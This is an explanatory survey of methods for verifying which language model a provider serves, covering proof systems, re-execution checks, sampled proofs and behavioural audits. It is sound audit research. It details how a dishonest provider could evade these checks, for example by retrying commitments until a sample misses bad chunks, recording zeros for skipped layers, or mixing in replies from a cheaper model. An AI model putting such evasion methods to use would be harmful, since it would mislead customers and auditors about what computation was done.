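A mistake in a proof system could make it accept false statements, so the team checked FlashProve's design in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The Lean work covers three properties: honest proofs pass, false statements almost never do, and proofs don't leak the witness. According to 杨, it makes up 95.2% of the repository, almost 400 megabytes, and Claude did most of the work on the project. Lean checks the proofs, so a reviewer doesn't have to read all of that, but someone has to read the theorem statements and decide whether they express the intended properties.

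FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that all three match. It has a slow verifier, proven in Lean to accept only statements covered by the theorem, and a fast C++ verifier for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the fast one is correct, but it could still in rare cases accept something it should reject. A careful customer could use the slow verifier for the responses that matter most.

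No formal proof covers the prover's code. A bug there cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, because the verifier is designed to withstand a malicious prover, so the customer depends mainly on the verifier being correct. But a bug in the prover could stop an honest provider from producing a proof, or leak the weights, for example if the random masks were predictable.

### Why the published speeds are hard to compare

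Several other groups have published proof systems for language models. The best-known early system, zkLLM (2024), handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg's comparison includes zkLLM's largest test. 孙 gives figures for VerInf, an earlier open-source system that also proved Maverick's computation. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines results that the start-up Attestable published in August 2026.

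| System | Model and hardware | Published speed | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B, one A100 | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Computation with approximated non-linear functions; hides weights |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, one DGX Spark | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | One pass over the text |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | All generated tokens; zero-knowledge |
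| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | 53 to 77 tokens per second | Model with integer matrix products; proof system not named |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 | 110 tokens per second | One output token by default; hides weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Whole reply, including sampling and where it stops; does not hide weights |

Sable's result works out at 44 tokens per second, and FlashProve's is two and a half times that. However, Sable's test used about 32.5 billion parameters per token and FlashProve's about 16.2 billion, by Solberg's count. To account for this difference, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. The result is 0.56 trillionths of a second for FlashProve, 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable, and 30.2 for zkLLM.

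That puts FlashProve and Sable roughly level, but the measure doesn't account for several differences between them. FlashProve hides the weights, which adds work. Sable handled texts of up to 16,384 tokens, where attention is about half of the work, and it checks every generated token along with the random choices. The two also ran on different GPUs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts like Maverick, Sable did much worse by the same measure, at 3.36 to 6.27. This is partly because some of Sable's work does not shrink when a token uses fewer experts. Solberg attributes part of the improvement over zkLLM to newer hardware.

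Sources disagree about how much zkLLM can prove. Gailly and colleagues say it handles only specific parts of inference, such as the softmax function, and present DeepProve as the first efficient system for proving complete replies. Solberg says zkLLM proves whole models. DeepProve's rates are also for much smaller computations. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the number Maverick uses for each token.

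A proof's size and the time needed to check it may matter more to a customer than the provider's speed. VerInf's proof took up 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and needed about 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. VerInf ran on a desktop machine far less powerful than an H100 server, which makes the proving times hard to compare but does not explain the difference in proof size. DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes and takes about 19 seconds to check on one core, which Solberg considers suitable for an auditor but not for every response.

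Attestable's figures would be the best for the customer, with proofs of 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes that take less than 0.65 seconds to check. They are also the hardest to assess, because the company calls them alpha results and does not name its proof system, and noze had found no public software for repeating the tests as of 12 August. In its launch post, the company claimed to have solved a problem that people considered impossible, while its technical post listed a limit of 16,000 tokens and the conversion of matrix products to integers.

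### When an honest provider cannot prove its answer

That conversion to integers can cause problems even if the provider is honest. Ordinary serving uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the answer is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, the answer is 1.01.

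GPU software adds numbers in a different order depending on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together, which can slightly change the rounded result. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that language-model APIs give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

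A proof needs one exact answer, so most systems replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has a fixed result. FlashProve does this with a 4-bit version of Maverick that a third party had released. The integer version is a slightly different model. Solberg reports that its top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of ordinary text.

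If an honest provider serves the 16-bit model, it can't prove a reply that contains a token the integer model would not have chosen. It would have to prove that the integer model chose that token, which is false, and a sound proof system won't produce a proof of a false statement. If disagreements between the two versions were independent, they would match on every token of a ten-token greedy reply only 37 to 49% of the time, and of a 100-token reply less than 0.1% of the time. The real match rates are probably higher, because a model's own writing tends to have fewer positions where the top two tokens score almost equally than text by other people. But even a low rate of disagreement per token becomes a serious problem over a long reply.

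A missing proof would then be very weak evidence of cheating. Honest providers would sometimes fail to produce one, so a dishonest provider could blame rounding whenever it served a cheaper model.

Song points out that whether the provider can produce a proof depends on the hidden weights, so each failure reveals something about them. A customer who suspected that a provider was running one of two models could send many prompts and note which ones came back without a proof. The two models would have close calls on different prompts, so the pattern would eventually reveal which one was running, even if each proof was perfectly zero-knowledge. Song shows that any failure rate above zero allows this, given enough requests.

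FlashProve's looser test for complete replies reduces the mismatches because it doesn't require each token to be the integer model's top-ranked one. This also weakens the proof, because the more tokens the test accepts, the more easily text from a similar but cheaper model can pass.

The provider could instead serve the integer version, as Solberg intends for Sable, so that the proof covers exactly the model that answered. Solberg built software to serve Qwen2.5-32B this way and compared the integer version with the 16-bit original. The score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 8.3%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary 8-bit version. The integer version generated text slightly faster than the 8-bit version when handling one request at a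 time, but at only 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32 at once. Using more precise numbers in the attention step would recover about a third of the lost accuracy, but Solberg estimates that this would add 30 to 68% to the proving time.

Serving the integer version can still fail. If a number exceeds the range the proof system allows, the integer function has no defined result and an honest prover has to stop. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of real text and in 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens designed to cause trouble, and found none in the three models tested. Someone who knew the weights could still search for such a case. A customer can run the integer version of an open model to confirm that a failure was genuine, but only the provider can do this for a closed model.

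Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves that a random sample of its operations stayed within normal rounding error.

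## Can cheaper checks of part of the computation be enough?

FlashProve-Next is one of several methods designed to take less work than a full proof, by checking only part of the computation or by accepting an approximate match. The main practical difference between these methods is whether the verifier needs the model's weights. In a re-execution check, the verifier runs the claimed model again and compares the results, so it needs the weights. With a sampled proof, it needs only a commitment to the weights, because the provider opens or proves a random part of its own computation.

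Running the model again to check a reply takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process it in a single prefill pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prefill is three to five times as fast as generating text, while *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it is up to 100 times as fast. A verifier can also save computation by checking only a random sample of replies.

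### Why two honest runs differ

Honest runs can add numbers in different orders and so round them differently, which means the verifier can't require identical results. In a mixture-of-experts model, the expert chosen for one customer's token can even depend on other customers' text in the same batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies.

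Software can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab built GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the model, software and type of GPU stay the same, the results are identical bit for bit, so a verifier can rerun the model once and check for an exact match. This would suit a provider checking its own servers, but it is less useful for comparing vendors that serve the same open model on different chips with different software. Reproducible routines can also be slower. According to Song, those in Verde, a 2025 system, slow 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98%.

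If the computation can be reproduced exactly, a customer can settle a disagreement between two servers without running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for two servers, at least one of them honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the computation to find the first step on which they disagree, then computes only that step. Finding it among a million steps would take about 20 rounds. The protocol needs exact reproduction because two honest servers could also disagree if rounding varied. It also needs a second server with the same model, which a customer of a closed model usually can't find.

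Most re-execution checks therefore tolerate small numerical differences and try to tell them apart from cheating.

### A compact record of activations

An early attempt, SVIP (2024), used a small extra model to turn the claimed model's activations into a fingerprint that users could check with a secret. A trusted intermediary had to supply the secrets and, as Anchuri and colleagues point out, keep changing them, because a provider could pose as a user to learn them.

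TOPLOC needs no intermediary. Rounding mostly disturbs small activations, which often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so the provider records only the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer for every 32 new tokens.

For Llama-3.1-8B, storing all the activations in that layer would take 32 tokens × 4,096 values × 2 bytes, or about 262 kilobytes. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through the 128 largest values, plotted with position in the layer as $x$ and value as $y$. It uses modular arithmetic, like the clock arithmetic of proof systems. The polynomial's 128 two-byte coefficients and the modulus take 258 bytes in total. The verifier reruns the model, finds its own 128 largest values, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and checks whether the two sets of values are close enough.

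Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on 2,000 prompts with four models, including the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Every reply passed when the verifier used the model that had written it and failed when the verifier used another. TOPLOC also detected hidden instructions, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement. It was worse at detecting quantisation, because 8-bit and 16-bit runs differed only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues consider TOPLOC's fixed threshold unsuccessful at detecting such small changes.

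A more basic weakness of TOPLOC is that it only confirms which activations the claimed model has when it reads the reply, so it doesn't show that the model wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model and then pass it once through the claimed model to make the record. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this leaves little reason to cheat, because the provider still has to run the claimed model. But if reading is three to five times as efficient as writing, as they estimate, a provider with a cheap enough substitute could save more than half the cost.

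### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, checks how the provider chose each token. It needs the reply and the seed, the number that determines the output of the software's random number generator. Many serving engines choose a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is its noise, and the temperature $T$ controls how much the noise counts. A verifier with the same seed generates the same noise, so its totals can differ from the provider's only if the scores differ.

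Suppose that $T=1$ and the claimed model gives "cat" a score of 5.0 and "dog" a score of 4.6. The seed gives noise of 0.2 and 0.7, so the totals are 5.2 and 5.3 and the model writes "dog". Ordinary rounding might move a score by 0.01, which is too little to change the choice here. But if the provider runs a quantised copy that scores "dog" at 4.4, the total for "dog" falls to 5.1 and the provider returns "cat". The verifier's own totals still favour "dog", so it records the gap between them, $5.3-5.2=0.1$. It records zero when the tokens match. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

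The verifier needs many tokens because a misconfigured model often chooses the same token as the correct one more than 95% of the time, compared with over 98% for honest runs. The table gives Karvonen and colleagues' results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of their three models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, counting only settings that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. The attention cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

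| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline score for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, was calculated without a limit on false alarms. With the 1% limit, the score is 0.977, which is still good. The small change in temperature went undetected because the honest runs came from two types of GPU and varied more than usual. The verifier detected that change within a few thousand tokens when it used the same set-up as the provider.

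The shared seed makes it hard for a provider to disguise a cheaper model. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how likely the reply's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by running a 4-bit model and adjusting the temperature until the average matched. The same method did not defeat Token-DiFR.

Activation-DiFR resembles TOPLOC but compresses activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. In tests, it detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, with a score of 0.985 under the 1% limit, and needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC. It can't detect text that a cheaper model wrote either.

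At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so Token-DiFR needs no seed and no help from the provider. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their divergence. A dishonest provider could pass such a test by serving the correct model only at temperature zero.

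To cover ordinary requests, a provider has to disclose how it generates the noise and let customers set the seed. According to the 2026 conference version of *DiFR*, a verifier could then check any logged request. A signed receipt that included the seed would prevent the provider from later claiming to have used a different one.

### Who can run the model again

Anyone with suitable hardware can check an open-weight model, because the weights are public. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights and, as Song points out, usually doesn't have the full input or the seed. The provider may have added a hidden system prompt, and the model may have written thousands of hidden reasoning tokens before its answer. Without that text, a verifier could not reproduce the answer even with the weights.

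Re-execution can still help with closed models if someone with access runs it. A provider could use it to find its own faults, such as Anthropic's token-selection bug of 2025. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top two. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average did not detect the bug, but a version that counted only rare, large gaps detected it with 10,000 tokens. A developer could use the same method to check a cloud company that serves its model, and an outside auditor could use it to check the developer. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, who would need the weights and complete logs of real requests.

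### Opening random paths

Anchuri and colleagues' main protocol works without giving the verifier the whole model. The provider publishes the root of a Merkle tree over its weights and, for each reply, another over the trace, the list of all activations in the computation. The customer picks a random number in the model's output layer. The provider reveals that number, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, along with the hashes that link them to the two roots. The customer checks that

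$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the chosen activation, $a_i$ are the activations that feed into it, $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Then it picks one of the $a_i$ at random and repeats the check one layer earlier, continuing until it reaches the prompt.

Checking isolated activations would be easier but less effective. In the experiments, a substitute model's activations mostly differed from the correct ones in later layers, so the substitute would usually pass a check in an early layer. The checks have to follow a complete path connecting the output to a prompt that the provider can't change. The provider only has to hash the trace and open a few entries, which Anchuri and colleagues say cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

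The guarantee is much weaker than that of a full proof. It covers a provider that runs another model with substantially different outputs and commits honestly to that model's trace. A lightly quantised copy may be too similar to the original for the guarantee to apply. A provider could also invent a trace. Several natural ways of doing so failed in tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, but more sophisticated changes to a language model's output could make detection very unlikely, a problem Anchuri and colleagues leave open. Every check also reveals real weights and activations, so a provider with a secret model could not use the protocol in its current form.

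### Why a small sample invites retries

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) combines sampling with cryptographic proofs. The provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. A hash of these commitments then selects a few chunks at random, and the provider proves that it computed them correctly. The provider also proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the reply.

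In their largest test, on Llama-2-70B, the provider proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds. The verifier needed 46.3 seconds and no weights. Three of the five were random choices from the other 161, so if one of those 161 was wrong, the chance of catching it was only 3/161, or 1.9%. Reaching 95% would take 160 separate audits of the same fault. A provider that skipped more work would be easier to catch. If 80 of the 161 were wrong, three samples would all miss them with probability

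$$\frac{81\cdot80\cdot79}{161\cdot160\cdot159}\approx 12.5\%.$$

But the hash of the provider's own commitments selects the chunks, so the provider can change a false number, recompute the hash and repeat until the sample avoids the bad chunks. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. If each attempt had a one-in-eight chance of success, evading the check would take about a tenth of a second on average.

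The proposed remedy is to let someone other than the provider choose the sample. An independent service first records exactly one set of commitments for the request, and the auditor then supplies a random value that determines the sample. If the provider could register several sets and pick one later, it could still search for a favourable sample.

The prototype also lacks zero-knowledge, and it proves the computation of an integer version of the model. In a test on 334,705 positions of ordinary text, the integer version chose the same next token as the floating-point version only about 85% of the time, so honest replies would often lack proofs.

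### How FlashProve-Next checks a sample

FlashProve-Next tries to solve both problems. The provider commits once to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It then serves the model with ordinary floating-point software, which records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, and a hash selects which blocks and tokens the provider has to prove.

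For each sampled block, the provider proves in zero-knowledge that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs to within a calculated rounding limit. Each check starts from the numbers the software used, so small errors from earlier blocks don't accumulate. If the GPU software stays within its stated limits, an honest provider can always produce a proof. This removes the leak from failed proofs that Song identified in other systems.

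None of the 392,928 honest blocks tested from two small models exceeded its limit, but this required changing a default setting in PyTorch, a common AI software library. With the default, 2,268 of 3,024 rows tested in two kinds of matrix product exceeded the limit, by up to 31 times. Changing the setting and using more precise output scores slowed a small model by 1.2 to 2.7%. Recording the data slowed a larger one by another 1 to 13%.

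### Where the 105 samples come from

If half of the computation is bad, one random sample misses the bad part with probability 0.5, and $k$ samples all miss it with probability $0.5^k$. Twenty samples would reduce that to about one in a million, which would be enough if the provider had only one attempt.

Song assumes instead that the provider can retry $2^{64}$ times over the life of the service, by changing a random value in its commitment each time. The chance that any attempt succeeds must stay below $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. Song reserves half of this allowance for other errors in the proof, leaving $2^{-41}$ for the sampling:

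$$2^{64}\times 0.5^k\le 2^{-41}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k\ge 105.$$

The provider needs 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation for the input, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each generated token. With a single pool, a provider could use a cheap model for every generated token and still replace far less than half of the total computation. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the generated tokens account for only about 5% of that total.

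A stricter limit on bad computation requires more samples, and the proving cost rises roughly in proportion.

| Limit in each pool | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

If the customer or an auditor supplies the random value after the provider has committed, retries become much harder. For this mode, Song allows $2^{30}$ attempts and a total risk of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. This requires 51 samples per pool, or 153 in total.

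### What the thresholds permit

At the default setting, the guarantee permits just under half of the computation in each pool, or just under half of the generated tokens, to deviate. Song writes that a provider could do this on every response and still be accepted. That describes the limit of the formal guarantee better than it describes what would happen, because a proof fails if any sampled item is bad. The actual chance of passing depends on how much is bad:

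| Bad share of one pool | Chance that all 105 samples miss it |
|---|---|
| 49% | about 1 in $5\times10^{30}$ |
| 20% | about 1 in 15 billion |
| 10% | about 1 in 64,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 3 |

Large deviations below the threshold are therefore still very risky for a provider, but it could hide a 10% deviation with about 64,000 retries. The samples protect even less against small changes to the text. If an intruder altered one token in a 500-token reply, which can be enough to make a program insecure, the samples would miss the change about 81% of the time on the first attempt.

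Song chose the default with larger savings in mind. Serving a different model makes nearly all of a response's computation bad. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, quantising every weight matrix to four bits made 68% of the computation bad, and 100% when Song also counted blocks that depended on a bad one.

Song added that wider count because a provider can skip half of the layers and record zeros as their inputs. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so almost every recorded product is correct. This cheat skipped 38% of the computation while making only 0.01% of it look bad. Song gives the bad share under the wider count as 98.7% in one place and 38% in another. The 38% figure would be below the default threshold.

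With long texts, a provider can also save computation and stay within the rounding limits by ignoring earlier tokens that have very little influence on the next one. Song estimates that someone who knew exactly which tokens to ignore could save 34 to 55% of the computation at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, or 19 to 37% if the software recorded one extra number per attention step. A real provider would have to predict which tokens to ignore, so it would probably save less. Song accepts this gap in the check and proposes that providers publish the possible saving for each text length.

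### The models and costs so far

Song has used all 315 samples only on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. Proving a single exchange, with 116 hidden reasoning tokens and a ten-token visible answer, took 65 minutes on a desktop GPU, about 1,000 times as long as generating it. The proof was 150 megabytes and took 12 seconds to check.

A newer version with 153 samples and an outside random value took 9.5 minutes on a more powerful GPU, about 103 times as long as generating the reply, and its proof was eight mebibytes. Song has not finished the argument that this version is zero-knowledge. The largest model with a proof of a complete reply is Qwen3-4B, but that test used six samples, far too few for the intended guarantee. The test on Qwen3-30B-A3B covered one component, revealed the weights it used and did not connect the result to the reply.

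So proofs that use sampling do not yet clearly take less computation than FlashProve's, which took about 72 times as much GPU time as reading the same text. Sampling may compare better on larger models, because the number of samples does not grow with the model. For now, Song suggests committing to every response but proving no more than 1% of them, which would keep the total computation for proving close to that for serving the model.

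## How well can behavioural tests identify a served model?

In a behavioural test, an auditor, who may be a customer or a researcher, sends prompts to an endpoint and compares the replies with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model (the reference model). The test needs no signature, special hardware or proof from the provider, and none of the seeds or activation records that DiFR and TOPLOC require.

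The auditor tests the hypothesis that the endpoint is honest, $H_0: P_{actual}(y|x)=P_{spec}(y|x)$ for every prompt $x$. A test can err by flagging an honest endpoint (a false alarm) or by missing a substitution. Its power is the probability that it catches a substitution. Auditors often accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a test with a power near 0.05 does no better than chance, because flagging 5% of endpoints at random would also give a power of 0.05.

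### Identity questions, classifiers and benchmarks

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open models and their 8-bit versions such questions, 500 times each. The models named their family and developer but not their size or precision. When asked about those directly, they succeeded less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a number. So even without a hidden instruction to lie, the answers would not distinguish Llama-3.1-405B from the 70B version.

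An auditor can instead test for differences in style by collecting text from several known models, training a smaller model to recognise which one wrote each sample, and then running this classifier on the endpoint's replies. In earlier work by Sun and others, this method identified the right model about 98% of the time across different models, and about 80% between larger and smaller models of one series.

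Cai and colleagues tried the same approach on quantised models. They generated 10,000 training samples and 1,000 validation samples from each of four models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, and from two 8-bit versions of each. They trained four kinds of classifier to tell each 8-bit version from its original. All 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the spread guessing would give on samples of this size.

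Benchmark scores were little better at identifying the model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.17% on MMLU and its 8-bit version 77.84%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame that setting for a slightly low score.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed comparing whole distributions of replies, a method they called model equality testing. It uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

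$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two replies from the reference model $P$, $y$ and $y'$ are two replies from the endpoint $Q$, and $k$ measures how similar two replies are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same token. If the models are identical, replies from different sources are on average as similar as replies from the same source, so the result is zero.

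Suppose every reply is one word, and $k$ is 1 if two words match and 0 otherwise. The reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two reference replies match with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Two endpoint replies match with probability 0.5, as do a reference reply and an endpoint reply. The squared discrepancy is $0.58+0.5-2(0.5)=0.08$.

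With a limited number of replies, the estimate is rarely exactly zero, even when the endpoint serves the claimed model. The auditor therefore pools the two sets of replies, randomly splits them again many times, recalculates the estimate for each split, and flags the endpoint if the original estimate is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones.

Cai and colleagues tried this test on 8-bit models, using 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens. On smaller models, its power (the probability of detecting a substitution) never reached 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every reply came from the quantised version. It did better on larger models. The test can also raise false alarms, because running the same weights on different serving software can produce a large discrepancy.

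### The rank-based uniformity test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use only one endpoint reply per prompt. They find where each token of the reply ranks in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then average the logarithms of those ranks to get a score. If a reply's three tokens were the reference model's 1st, 1st and 20th choices, its score would be $(0+0+3.0)/3=1.0$.

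The auditor also generates 100 replies to the same prompt with the reference model and ranks the endpoint's score among theirs on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly. The auditor flags the endpoint if the spread is too uneven.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 API calls each. The table gives each test's power, averaged over every share of substituted replies from 0 to 100%.

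| Substitute | Rank-based test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Four-bit quantisation is often detectable, but neither test reliably detected the 8-bit versions. Both tests detected hidden jailbreak instructions much more easily, with scores of 0.75 or higher.

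On live services, the rank-based test flagged Llama in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. The equality test flagged Mistral at Hugging Face every time, but the cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

### Log-probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. An auditor can run the reference model on the same text and compare the values. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method, because even quantisation changes the values. However, the values also changed slightly between types of GPU and versions of the serving software.

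The provider decides whether to supply log-probabilities. Of the eleven services Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four, including Anthropic's, returned none, and no service returned them for more than the top 20 tokens at each step.

*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of inference services, turns this kind of comparison into a fidelity score out of 100. It compares an endpoint's token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts with those of the developer's own API. It classes endpoints that score at least 99.5 as faithful and those below 95 as quantised or modified. It does not penalise providers that disclose quantisation in the product's name.

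### What mixing does to the signal

A provider can make substitution much harder to detect by substituting only some replies. If it uses a cheaper model $R$ for a share $s$ of them, the endpoint's distribution is $Q=(1-s)P+sR$, which differs from the reference by $Q-P=s(R-P)$. The squared discrepancy depends on the square of this difference, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=s^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R).$$

When 10% of replies come from the substitute model, one hundredth of the signal remains. In the yes-or-no example, the mixed endpoint would answer "yes" 68% of the time, and the squared discrepancy would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008. The random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of replies, so the auditor would need about 100 times as many. In Cai and colleagues' experiment on larger models, the test did no better than chance once the substituted share fell to 20%, which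 leaves 4% of the signal.

An auditor can avoid much of this loss by looking for individual replies that the claimed model would hardly ever write. Substituting fewer replies makes these rarer but no less unusual. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use this idea in a test called IRIS. It asks the endpoint for random numbers or strings of digits, which each model produces with its own biases, and a classifier marks the replies that are untypical of the claimed model. If the classifier marks a substitute's reply with probability $q$, the number of queries needed to find at least one with probability $1-\delta$ is

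$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{s\,q}.$$

For $s=0.1$, $q=0.5$ and a 5% chance of missing, the test needs 60 queries. Halving $s$ doubles that number instead of quadrupling it, but only if the classifier almost never marks an honest reply. When the two models write similar replies, the number of queries again grows as $1/s^2$.

In tests on 17 models, IRIS detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 using 80 queries, and its false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that the classifier could separate well enough. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models, which a provider that wants a cheap substitute is likely to choose.

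### Allowing for honest differences

An honest provider may choose its own temperature, add a default system prompt or penalise repeated words, and each choice changes the distribution of replies. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an endpoint with 16 to 19 acceptable configurations instead of one.

They score each reply under the claimed model by

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (u_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

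where $u_t$ is how surprising token $t$ is to the model, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the average and variance that the model itself predicts for that surprise. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the scores together. The auditor removes this shift by finding the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies still above 3. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, the auditor flags the endpoint if more than 7 of 200 are above 3. With 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute, so fewer than half of those have to stand out.

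The table gives the power for 10% substitution with 200 requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
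| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. These are the best published results for detecting substitution in a small share of replies. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a GPU. The method is much weaker when the substitute is the previous release of the same model. It also failed to flag endpoints that served 4-bit weights when the replies were short. The researchers simulated substitution by mixing real replies from the substitutes with replies they generated themselves, so the results don't show whether the method works against a provider that is trying to hide the substitution.

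Results depend heavily on the list of acceptable configurations. When the list omitted the settings that penalise repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits that used short replies. The equality and rank-based tests, calibrated on the same wider list that included those settings, had no power to detect 10% substitution.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

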